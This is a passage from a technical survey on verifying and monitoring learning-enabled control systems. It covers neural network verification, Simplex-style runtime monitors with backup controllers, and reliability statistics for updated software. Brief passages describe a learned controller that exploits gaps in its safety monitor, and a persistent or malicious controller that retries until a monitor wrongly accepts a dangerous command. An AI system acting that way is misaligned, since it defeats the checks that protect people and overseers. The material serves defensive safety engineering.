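Someone who wants a guarantee about the program that will run can verify its code instead. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, raising the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999.

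Researchers tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of C code, from single functions to whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct verdict for each piece in advance. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Verifiers that assume exact arithmetic can handle far larger networks, but their proofs don't rule out that rounding could make the deployed program violate the requirement.

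Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. One safeguard is to have the verifier write out its proof so that a simpler, independent program can check it. These proofs can be enormous because their length depends on the number of splits. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose proving the requirement for a smaller network and separately proving that the smaller network's range of outputs always covers the original's. They have not yet tested how much this saves.

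### Reusing work after an update

A verifier can reuse some of its earlier work when the question changes but the network doesn't. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) has the verifier record each combination of neuron states it has ruled out. In the worked example, it would record that no input with neuron 1 inactive can push y above 2.5. If the next question limits both inputs to between −0.5 and 0.5, that fact is still true and the verifier can skip the case. Reusing these records made verification up to 1.9 times faster in tasks such as finding how far an image can change before its label does.

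The method is unsafe after a change to the weights, and Elsaleh and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Before the change, the verifier would also have recorded that no input with both neurons active can break the requirement. When the weight rises to 1.3, the input x₁ = x₂ = 1 activates both neurons and breaks it. A verifier that reused its old record would skip this case and wrongly report that the requirement had been proved.

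A safer shortcut is to keep the old proof's division of the problem into cases and recompute all the bounds. Elsaleh and colleagues mention earlier work that restarts a search from the final cases of a previous one. In the worked example, the verifier would go straight to the three cases that finished the proof and skip the two failed attempts, so it would compute three sets of bounds instead of five. The result is sound because it doesn't depend on the old bounds. The time saved depends on the size of the update, since a large one may require different splits.

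### Regions of weights that stay proven

Engineers can also do the verification work before the update. In the worked example, h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2, so y can't exceed 2.5 as long as both output weights stay at or below 1.25. An engineer who knew this in advance could accept an update after checking those two weights. Similarly, a controller's Lyapunov proof still holds after an update if the weights have stayed within a radius calculated beforehand.

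In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute such regions for real networks. Each region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. To certify it, they carry intervals through the network as in step 1 above, except that the intervals describe the weights and each input is a fixed test example. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. After an update, they move any weight that has left the box back to the nearest limit. The guarantee then holds regardless of the data or training method that produced the update.

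A box containing only the current weights would be safe but would allow no updates, so the researchers search for a large one. The largest box is not necessarily the best, because the search tends to widen the limits on weights that hardly affect the output while leaving little room to change those the next task needs. The researchers therefore save boxes during the search and choose among them later.

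The requirement is weaker than the ones in the rest of this section. It is that *average* accuracy on the original task stays above a chosen level, and it holds only with a stated confidence, because the test examples are a sample. If N is the number of examples and β the accepted chance of error, the safety margin is

√( ln(1/β) / 2N )

With 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, the margin is 4.8 percentage points, so every network in the box must score at least 94.8% on the sample to guarantee 90% accuracy. The guarantee covers only inputs like those in the sample, so it may not hold under distribution shift, even if all the weights stay in the box.

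An average can hide a dangerous failure. A pedestrian detector could miss every wheelchair user and still keep its average performance within the set limits if wheelchair users were rare enough in the test data.

The networks were small or mostly frozen. One had two convolutional layers and a final layer, and learned handwritten digits two at a time. For a harder set of photographs, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, but trained only its last layer after the first task. Depth is the main obstacle, because interval bounds get looser with every layer and the weights in the early layers may have almost no room to change. Even on the digits, average accuracy fell as tasks accumulated in the two harder versions of the test, although the guaranteed minimum held.

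### Whether the requirement is the right one

VNN-COMP takes each network and requirement as given, so its scores don't measure how much of a proof still holds after retraining or whether the requirement was worth proving. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a robot's vision still recognises an object after the camera moves, but the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre, smaller than those of a camera on a moving robot.

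Requirements are harder to specify for language. One benchmark checks whether a small classifier recognises certain sentences, such as someone asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Each test uses the smallest box that contains the numbers for a set of generated rewordings of a sentence, and the verifier must prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. Other rewordings may fall outside the box, so the proof may not cover them. The proof covers the classifier's 4,000 parameters but not the language model that produced the numbers.

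Tests on physical hardware can also expose problems in requirements that looked complete. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 formal requirements covering, for example, where the arm should grip and how hard. They used both proofs made in advance and monitors that ran alongside the software. The monitors detected faults that the engineers deliberately introduced. But when the team moved from simulation to a physical test rig, it found gaps between requirements that had seemed satisfactory and what the hardware could do.

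## Mathematical guarantees from a monitor and a backup controller

The Simplex architecture began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the kind of problem Simplex addresses. A factory's research department had found a way to improve the product's yield and quality. The software change was simple, but the line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the original code had left and the last attempt to modify that code had taken the whole process down.

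Critical systems often guarded against computer failure by running identical software on several computers and following the majority. This standard protection didn't help with software upgrades, a problem Sha and colleagues call an "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

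Simplex does not require the old and new controllers to issue identical commands, as long as both keep the plant within the same safety limits. A new controller first runs with its output monitored but not used. Once the output settles, the new controller takes over, and a trusted "safety unit" can take control back. Engineers can give the safety unit higher priority on the processor, so that a new program stuck in a loop can't deprive it of computing time.

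Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on a computer that balanced an inverted pendulum. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bug they liked. Their changes could improve the pendulum's control but not worsen it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the architecture to a process used in making semiconductors in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*. No demonstration can include every possible bug, so the general claim needs a proof.

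### The stopping-distance proof

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. It is d metres away and moving at v metres per second, and its motor and brakes can each change its speed by at most 1 metre per second every second. The backup controller brakes as hard as it can. Braking at a rate b from speed v takes v²/2b metres, so with b = 1 the car can stop in time only if

v² ≤ 2d

At 8 metres, the limit is 4 metres per second. The safe set consists of all states in which the speed is within the limit for that distance. The function h = 2d − v² is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it.

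The monitor has to fire while h is still positive, because once h is negative the car can't stop before it hits the wall. How early it has to fire depends on how long it takes to react.

Suppose the monitor checks the car every τ seconds and the main controller can do anything in between. The worst it can do is accelerate fully, which raises the speed to v + τ and uses up vτ + τ²/2 metres. The car must still be able to stop from there:

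(v + τ)² ≤ 2(d − vτ − τ²/2), which simplifies to v² + 4vτ + 2τ² ≤ 2d

The limit at eight metres falls from 4 to 3.80 metres per second with ten checks a second, and to 3.06 with two. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes margins of this kind, based on the fastest possible change in one time step, as a common technique.

A monitor that reads each command can be less cautious. If the car holds an acceleration u for the whole step, then at the end of it

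h(new) = h − 2v(1 + u)τ − u(1 + u)τ²

At eight metres and 3.9 metres per second, with the monitor checking ten times a second, full acceleration would lower h from 0.79 to −0.79 by the next check, so the monitor rejects it. Coasting would lower h to 0.01, so the monitor accepts it. Full braking would keep h at 0.79.

The monitor has to check the whole step, not just its end. A car 6 centimetres from the wall and moving at 0.3 metres per second is inside the safe set. If it holds u = −0.5 for a full second, the formulas put it 1 centimetre from the wall at the end, rolling backwards, but it would have hit the wall after about a quarter of a second. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires the monitor to switch if a command could cause harm during the step or leave the system outside the safe set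 at the end.

The proof then takes four steps.

1. At some check, the system is in the safe set.
2. If the monitor accepts the command, no harm occurs before the next check, and the system is in the safe set when that check comes.
3. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup controller takes over. From anywhere in the safe set, it keeps the system in the safe set.
4. Either way, the next check starts where this one did, and the argument repeats.

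So a system that starts in the safe set never comes to harm, a result called the Simplex theorem. The proof doesn't depend on how the main controller chose its command, which could come from a neural network that keeps learning or from faulty code. Engineers can therefore replace the main controller without a new proof.

For most plants, h after one step isn't a simple polynomial, so Damare and colleagues approximate it with a Taylor series and subtract the largest possible error. They applied the method to a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, in which a neural network controlled the voltage. The system stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network.

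Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, checked a general version of the argument with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. In one of their examples, one drone follows another and brakes if it gets too close. Working through the proof showed that it needed an upper limit on the time between checks.

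However, the switching distance printed in the paper is too short. The formula treats the follower as braking during the delay between checks, when it hasn't started to brake, so the margin shrinks as the delay grows. With a closing speed of 4 metres per second, braking at 1 metre per second squared and half a second between checks, the formula gives 7.9 metres for a manoeuvre that can take 10. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, since the theorem prover works from a separate file, but an engineer who copied the formula would build an unsafe monitor.

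### What the theorem needs from the rest of the system

The guarantee holds whatever the main controller does, but its margin for delay assumes that the motor can't accelerate the car faster than 1. A stronger motor could violate that assumption, even though new software for the main controller doesn't affect it.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the guarantee holds even if the main controller is replaced by any other, including a malicious one, in the middle of a run. Every command must pass through the monitor, and the backup's own proof must hold. The monitor must also work out the whole set of permitted commands without relying on information from the main controller, and accept only commands from that set.

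Engineers can easily break the condition about the permitted set. Suppose a monitor tests each proposed command separately and has a 5% chance of accepting a dangerous one. When it refuses a command, the main controller proposes another, as many modern planners do. If every proposal is dangerous and the test's errors are independent, the chance that the monitor accepts at least one is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. An update that makes the main controller more persistent could make the system less safe even if the monitor stays the same.

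Errors also add up over time. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If engineers add the risks of all the checks, each check can have a failure probability of only about 3 in 10¹⁴ to meet aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Wan and colleagues avoid the need for a separate risk limit on each check. They use fixed rules to calculate the permitted set from a range of states that probably includes the true one. The only statistical risk is then that the range misses the true state at some point, and they can bound that risk once for the whole run.

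### Weaker brakes

Suppose wear reduces the car's maximum braking from 1 to 0.8. The true condition becomes v² ≤ 1.6d, and the limit at eight metres falls to about 3.6 metres per second. The monitor still uses the old formula, which lets the car reach 4 metres per second if we ignore the margin for delay. From that speed the car needs ten metres to stop but has only eight, so it hits the wall at about 1.8 metres per second with its brakes fully on.

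The monitor and the backup both worked as designed, and the theorem is still true, but its assumption about the brakes is false. The margin for delay can't be relied on to cover the error in that assumption, because the delay may use it up. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha identify this as a general weakness of Simplex. It handles software failures well, but a physical failure can change the plant so much that the original design no longer works.

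An update to the main controller can expose a false assumption that had been harmless for years. If the old controller never drove above 3 metres per second at this distance, nobody would have noticed the weak brakes. A new controller that has learned to drive up to the monitor's limit would crash. The theorem doesn't need a new proof after such an update, but the update is a good reason to test the brakes.

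The usual remedy is to calculate the safe set for the worst brakes the car might have. The car then has to approach walls more slowly even when its brakes are perfect. Someone also has to decide that 0.8 is the worst case, and as with the repairs to adaptive control, that number has to come from tests of the machine.

### Calculating the safe set in advance or during operation

Stopping distance can be calculated with school physics, but for most machines nobody can write down the exact safe set. Engineers can calculate an approximate set before deployment, which makes each check quick. The calculation becomes intractable when the machine has many variables, and the result often leaves out some safe states.

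Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a damped spring whose position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1. They use a Lyapunov function to prove that an ellipse covering about 69% of that square is safe. Part of the remaining 31% is also safe, but the monitor still has to trigger there.

Alternatively, the monitor can simulate during operation what would happen if the backup took over after the proposed command. It accepts the command if the simulated path avoids harm and ends in a small region that engineers have already proved safe. For the car, this region could be any standstill short of the wall. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its path might end in a circling pattern. Because the final region is safe indefinitely, a prediction of a few seconds can support a claim about all later time.

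With prediction, the backup also doesn't have to find a safe path every time. When it can't find one, the system can follow the last safe path it found. But long predictions are less accurate, and a simulation that checks only certain moments can miss a collision that happens between them.

Predictions also have to finish on time, and Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that small onboard computers may be too slow. They calculate safe regions for many conditions before deployment, and the robot assembles the relevant ones as it drives. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds.

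Neither approach solves the problem of the weak brakes. A simulation that assumes braking of 1 makes the same mistake as the formula.

### Switching controllers or filtering commands

A Simplex switch can take the car from full acceleration to full braking in one step. A safety filter intervenes more gradually. The common kind uses a barrier function, such as h, and sends the command closest to the main controller's that satisfies

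ḣ + αh ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Deep inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all. For the car, ḣ = −2v(1 + u), so the rule becomes

u ≤ −1 + αh/2v

Here is the result at eight metres with α = 1, when the main controller asks for full acceleration (u = 1):

| Speed (m/s) | h | Highest u the rule permits | Command sent |
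|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3.5 | 3.75 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Inside the safe set, full braking always satisfies the rule, so the filter always has a command to send. The derivation assumes continuous checking, so a filter that acts at intervals also needs a margin for delay.

Using the distance d as the barrier function h would be the same mistake as monitoring only for contact. The rate of change of d is −v, which doesn't contain u, so the filter couldn't influence it directly.

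Sources disagree about what causes *chatter*, the rapid alternation of commands that wears out machinery. Hobbs and colleagues blame switching and recommend filters as a cure, while Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a fault of filters. Both can be right, depending on α. In the table, a small error in the measured speed changes the command only slightly. With α = 10, the filter intervenes only when the car is close to the limit, and then sharply. It permits full acceleration at 3.8 metres per second but only coasting at 3.9, so sensor noise of 0.1 metres per second would make the car lurch.

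A filter may also have no safe command available when there are two hazards. If a lorry is following close behind the car, braking for the wall may cause a rear collision, and no command may satisfy both rules. Simplex systems have the same problem because two separate proofs, each with its own backup, don't prove that the system can avoid both hazards at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also leave its permitted airspace. A design with separate monitors might avoid the ground first and cross the boundary as a result. An integrated design can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but costs much more to develop.

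Some systems mix the two controllers' commands instead, giving the backup more weight as danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues point out that the commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average is straight ahead.

### Handing control back

An *unlatched* monitor, which returns control as soon as the danger has passed, can also cause chatter, with the main controller accelerating and the backup braking on alternate checks. A *latched* monitor keeps the backup in charge until a release condition holds, for example that a fixed time has passed, the vehicle has stopped or a human operator has approved the switch. Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter jets out of dives, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft's path is clear.

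The release condition doesn't affect the Simplex theorem, because the monitor checks the first command after the handover like any other. Damare and colleagues therefore use a rule of thumb. Its main part returns control if h would last a chosen number of steps at its present rate of change. This works badly for the car, because full braking keeps h constant and the rule then returns control almost immediately. They also describe a stricter version, based on the fastest possible change in h, which guarantees a minimum time before the backup has to step in again but may keep the backup in control longer than necessary.

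Switching can also destabilise a system that has several backup controllers, even if each is stable on its own. Each controller may have its own Lyapunov function, and a switch can happen when the new controller's function is high. Jäger and colleagues mention two remedies. Engineers can prove that the relevant function falls with each switch, or impose a minimum time between switches so that it can fall.

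Slagel and colleagues prove a separate rule about regaining normal operation. It guarantees that at least one run, but not necessarily every run, returns the system to a state where the main controller may resume. A system could therefore satisfy the rule and still leave the backup in control indefinitely.

### Turning goals into deadlines

The Simplex theorem rules out collisions but doesn't require the car to move, so a car that stays parked in front of the wall forever satisfies it.

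A monitor also could not enforce a rule that the car must *eventually* reach a charging point, because software cannot check such a rule unless it includes a deadline.

Rushby gives a real example of how a deadline can help. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry. Other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumping between tanks, and the system relied on whichever was healthier to send the commands. The one it chose had a fault that stopped it from sending any. The backup systems stayed off because they would start only if both computers reported failure. Monitoring an hourly deadline for running the pumps would have revealed the problem, but monitoring the computers' detailed requirements wouldn't have, because the requirements themselves were at fault.

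A monitor can enforce a deadline only if it switches to the backup while the backup still has time to finish the job. Suppose the charging point is right against the wall, eight metres from the parked car, and the car has to stop there within a minute. The fastest trip, accelerating for half the distance and braking for the rest, takes 2√8, or about 5.7, seconds. The monitor therefore has to act before the time left falls below 5.7 seconds, so the safe set now depends on the time left as well as distance and speed. The deadline makes the goal enforceable, but it requires a more complex backup that can drive to the charging point instead of just braking.

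### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

A monitor can also check the assumptions behind a design-time proof or behind its own safe set. For the car, it could compare the braking it commands with the braking it measures. Under full braking, h stays constant if the brakes deliver 1, but falls at a rate of 0.4v if they deliver 0.8, which is 1.6 per second at 4 metres per second. Any hard stop would reveal the fault, but this would help only if it happened before a stop where safety depended on full braking.

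Ruchkin and colleagues planned a similar check on how their underwater vehicle responds to commands. They also warn against multiplying the probabilities that separate assumptions hold, because a single cause can break several at once. For example, murky water can make an obstacle detector miss obstacles, report ones that aren't there and misjudge distances.

The logic that connects the assumptions also needs checking. According to the paper's explanation, missed obstacles matter only while the detector reports no obstacle, and phantom obstacles matter only while it reports one, but the printed formula swaps these conditions. A monitor built from that formula would ignore missed obstacles while the detector reports no obstacle, which is when they are dangerous.

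*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends letting the learned controller act only while the assumptions supporting its behaviour hold. Switching to the backup when an assumption fails makes sense if the problem is, say, a faulty learned obstacle detector that the backup doesn't use, but it doesn't help when the backup depends on the same assumption, as it does with the brakes. A better response to a brake problem is to change the 1 in the monitor's formula to 0.8 while the car is still inside the smaller safe set.

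Engineers can't write a monitor for an assumption they don't know they are making. Rushby suggests recording how a program behaves during testing, such as the order of its steps and the relationships between its variables, and raising an alarm when it departs from that pattern. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs apply a similar idea to learned models. An alarm might mean a serious fault or a situation that nobody tested, so in doubtful cases Rushby would log the alarm instead of intervening. Monitoring a system that keeps learning is harder still, because each update can change what counts as normal.

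### Assumptions that no monitor can check

Two hypothetical cars, identical except for their brakes, are both eight metres from a wall and moving towards it at 3.5 metres per second. One has weak brakes, but neither car has braked yet, so their sensor readings are the same. Another tenth of a second of full acceleration would be safe for the car with good brakes but would leave the other unable to stop before the wall.

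Wan and colleagues prove a limit on what any monitor can do in this position. Let δ measure how different the sensor data from the two cars are, from 0 for indistinguishable to 1 for completely distinguishable. Then

missed detection rate + false alarm rate + δ ≥ 1

If δ is zero, a monitor that lets the good car accelerate 99% of the time must also let the weak one accelerate at least 99% of the time. A better algorithm or a faster computer would not change this. The designer can only choose which error to accept, and the right choice depends on the application. Hobbs and colleagues note that a lift can tolerate many false alarms from its door sensor, because people can almost always take the stairs.

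Better data, for example from an early brake test, can lower this limit. If light braking raised δ to 0.9, the two error rates would still add up to at least 10%, while harder braking could bring that minimum close to zero. But a brake test measures the grip under the car at that moment, and stopping depends on the grip over the next eight metres. If there is ice there that the sensors can't detect, the monitor will register it only when the car starts to slide.

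## Probability arguments for combining proof, testing and a backup

The Simplex theorem rules out harm if its assumptions hold. Whoever decides to deploy a system must also judge how likely it is that an assumption, a proof or a piece of code is wrong. Testing can supply only some of these probabilities.

### What testing alone can show

If a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). A long run without failures is therefore evidence that λ is small. For 95% confidence that λ is below a target, the run must last about 3 divided by the target. Showing that a system meets aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

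Butler and Finelli (1993) looked for ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and found none. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the average wait for one failure is 114,000 years with ten copies on test and 114 years with 10,000.

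Extrapolating from earlier bug fixes doesn't help either. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Testing works much better for systems that rarely have to act. A reactor's protection system has to respond only when something goes wrong, and testers can simulate these occasions, called *demands*, whenever they like. About 30,000 demands without a failure give 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than one in 10,000, provided that the test demands match the real ones in kind and frequency. Testers can't use this method for flight-control software because it reads new inputs ten or more times a second.

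A change to the software restarts the count of failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can increase the failure rate by any amount, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards can restore confidence. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 machines runs day and night and gets an update every month. It accumulates 7.3 million hours between updates, which can support a claim of about four failures in ten million hours, a failure rate some 400 times aviation's target. Online learning adds to the difficulty because a changing failure rate takes more testing to establish than a constant one.

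### Why a second program does not square the odds

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write several programs to the same specification and the system follows the majority. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each run once a second and fail on one run in a million. The system's chance of failing in an hour is about one in 100 million if the programs fail independently, but could be as high as about one in 100 if they don't.

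Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests and was then run on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight versions failed, while only about 126 such tests would be expected if the versions failed independently.

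The students made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. More than one student missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

Two programs can fail together more often than their separate failure rates suggest, even if they share no mistakes. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000. If their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on one demand in 10,000, a hundred times more often than the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall rates.

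Knight and Leveson studied short programs, of 327 to 1,004 lines, and concluded only that reliability may be lower than independence predicts, not that extra versions are useless. But nobody can measure the benefit of extra versions at the very low failure rates where it matters. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. That joint failure rate is a thousand times higher than independence predicts, yet a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure.

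According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting again with writing many versions of the same program, now that language models write code cheaply. Cost was a real obstacle, but removing it does not make the versions fail independently.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the problem by asking whether the second program might have no faults. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to call it faultless. The secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults.

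Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. B is "perfect" if it will never have a safety-critical failure, however long it runs. Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the chance that B is *not* perfect.

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails. A system failure therefore requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
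3. B's imperfection is a fact about B as a whole, not about today's demand. Learning that B has a flaw somewhere says nothing about whether A will fail *this time*.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and the chance of system failure on a demand is at most p_A × p_B.

Hard demands do no damage to this argument. They make two fallible programs fail together, but they don't change whether B is perfect.

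If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and B has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in a million. If someone then updates A and nobody examines the result, a cautious assessor must set p_A to 1. The bound rises to one in 100 and depends only on the backup.

Setting p_A to 1 also avoids a weakness in step 3. A learned main controller trained with the monitor running may learn to exploit gaps in the monitor. A's failures would then depend on B's flaws, so multiplying the two probabilities would be wrong, but the bound of p_B alone would still hold.

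The one in 100 is the probability that B has a flaw, which every copy in the fleet would share, rather than a frequency. A perfect B never fails, and an imperfect B may fail only occasionally. If tests showed that an imperfect B would fail on at most one demand in 1,000, the bound would improve to one in 100,000. But an updated main controller can lead the machine into different kinds of trouble, and B's test record may not apply to those. The probability that B is perfect covers every kind of demand, so it still applies after the update.

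For a main controller that runs continuously, Littlewood and Rushby multiply its rate of safety violations by the chance that the monitor is imperfect. They consider chances between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for a well-verified channel. If the chance is one in 10,000, a main controller that breaks a safety rule once in 100,000 hours would meet the billion-hour target. The fleet of 10,000 machines could demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence in 30 hours without a failure. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion hours directly would take the fleet 34 years.

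### Doubts that the two channels share

The multiplication is valid for known values of p_A and p_B, but assessors have only estimates, and the same doubt can affect both estimates. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the designers misunderstood what the system must do. If they did, B is certainly imperfect and A fails on one demand in 100. If they didn't, both always work. On average, A still fails on one demand in 10,000 and B still has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect. But the chance that the system fails is one in 10,000, not the one in a million found by multiplying those averages.

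Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to include a probability C that a common fault defeats both channels, and use C + p_A × p_B as the bound. They suggest one in 100,000 for C, which is also the recommended limit for claims about common faults in British civil nuclear systems. With p_A at one in 1,000 and p_B at one in 100, the total is two in 100,000. In the earlier example it is 1.1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from C, so a better backup would hardly reduce the total.

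They also report a method, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that needs no assumption about how the beliefs are linked. An assessor who is 95% sure that p_A is below one in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same for p_B, can be 85% sure that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The method can't resolve the remaining 15% doubt. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later relaxed "perfect" to "quasi-perfect", but linked beliefs remained a difficulty.

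For aircraft monitors, Littlewood and Rushby drop C, arguing that a monitor and the system it watches have such different jobs that beliefs about them should be independent. They keep a separate term for shared parts such as sensors, and expect good design to make it small. That expectation is optimistic for the racing car, whose steering network and monitor might both read the same LiDAR. To meet the billion-hour target, the shared LiDAR would have to cause less than one failure per billion hours, which testing can't establish.

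### Backups that act when they should not

A second channel that can shut down a reactor can also shut it down for no reason. Littlewood and Rushby count these needless activations separately, because the main channel's reliability does nothing to reduce them. For a monitor, the rate is at most

(rate of needless alarms if the monitor is imperfect) × (chance that it is imperfect in this respect)

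plus a term for shared parts. They weight this rate by the cost of a needless alarm and add it to the weighted rate of missed dangers. If an alarm only prompts pilots to run through a checklist, a modest claim is enough. If it triggers something drastic, they suggest that the chance of imperfection may have to be as low as one in a million. Failure-free testing of the monitor can relax that to about one in 1,000.

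Even a perfect monitor, meaning one that always applies its rule correctly, can do harm. On an Airbus A300 in 1997, a monitor that worked as specified classified real but extreme roll rates as faulty data and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were recovering from a stall. How well a rule identifies danger varies with the situation, so engineers have to estimate its reliability. An update can lower that reliability without any fault in the monitor. For example, a main controller that learns sharper manoeuvres could trip an old rule about roll rates more often.

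### Credit for a record earned before an update

Restarting the count of past use at zero after every update is safe but wasteful, since most updates don't ruin a system. The international standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, say one might reasonably call this requirement "too Draconian".

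Their alternative is *conservative Bayesian inference*. Ordinary Bayesian methods require assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before seeing the evidence. In the conservative version, assessors state a few beliefs they can defend, then find the most pessimistic result consistent with them.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, start with an old version that fails on one demand in 1,000 and an assessor who is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Nothing limits how bad the new version might be otherwise, so in the worst case there is a 10% chance that it always fails, and its expected failure rate is about one in ten. If the assessor is 99% sure that the old version failed on no more than one demand in 1,000, ten successful tests of the new version bring the worst-case expected failure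 rate down to about one in 200, and 1,000 bring it close to one in 1,000. Further successful tests do not lower it.

That floor disappears if the assessor also believes the old version may have been perfect. If the assessor puts that chance at 50%, 10,000 successful demands lower the worst case to about one in 27,000.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old version's estimated failure rates as a starting point for the new one is optimistic, even when the new version is certainly no worse. If the old version was bad, the new one may pass the tests and still fail often enough to matter. In one of their examples, after 100,000 successful demands, this shortcut gives about 9 failures per million demands, while the worst case is 26.

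Salako and colleagues apply the method to a self-driving car that moves from one city to another, and the same mathematics covers a software update. The company wants 95% confidence that the car has fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the record of human drivers. It starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that in each city. Without using any earlier record, it needs 75.5 million fatality-free miles. Their formulas give these requirements when it does use one:

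| Fatality-free miles before the change | New miles needed if 80% confident the change did no harm | If 95% confident | If 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.5 million | 88 million | 51 million | 12 million |
| 460 million | 92 million | 17 million | none |
| 10 billion | 188 million | 112 million | none |

The old record adds no support for the new version at 80%, but it adds a lot at 95%, until the record becomes so good that it counts against the new version. This odd result arises because the company's stated beliefs allow the car to be dangerous after the change precisely when it was nearly perfect before, and a huge record makes it very likely that the car was nearly perfect. An assessor who finds this possibility absurd has to state and defend a belief that excludes it.

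The 99% column shows how much depends on a number that cannot be estimated from driving before the change, however much there is. Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar changes have made things worse, a history that someone would have to collect for retrained networks. They also warn against choosing the form of belief that gives the most favourable answer.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds similar limits. In one example, a vehicle has completed 200 driving scenarios without failure since its conditions changed. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from before the change raises confidence in the vehicle's safety only from 84% to 90%, and adding more scenarios from before the change has almost no effect.

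All these calculations also assume that successive runs are independent, which is false for a thousand trips along the same road. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) gives a way to include doubt about this assumption.

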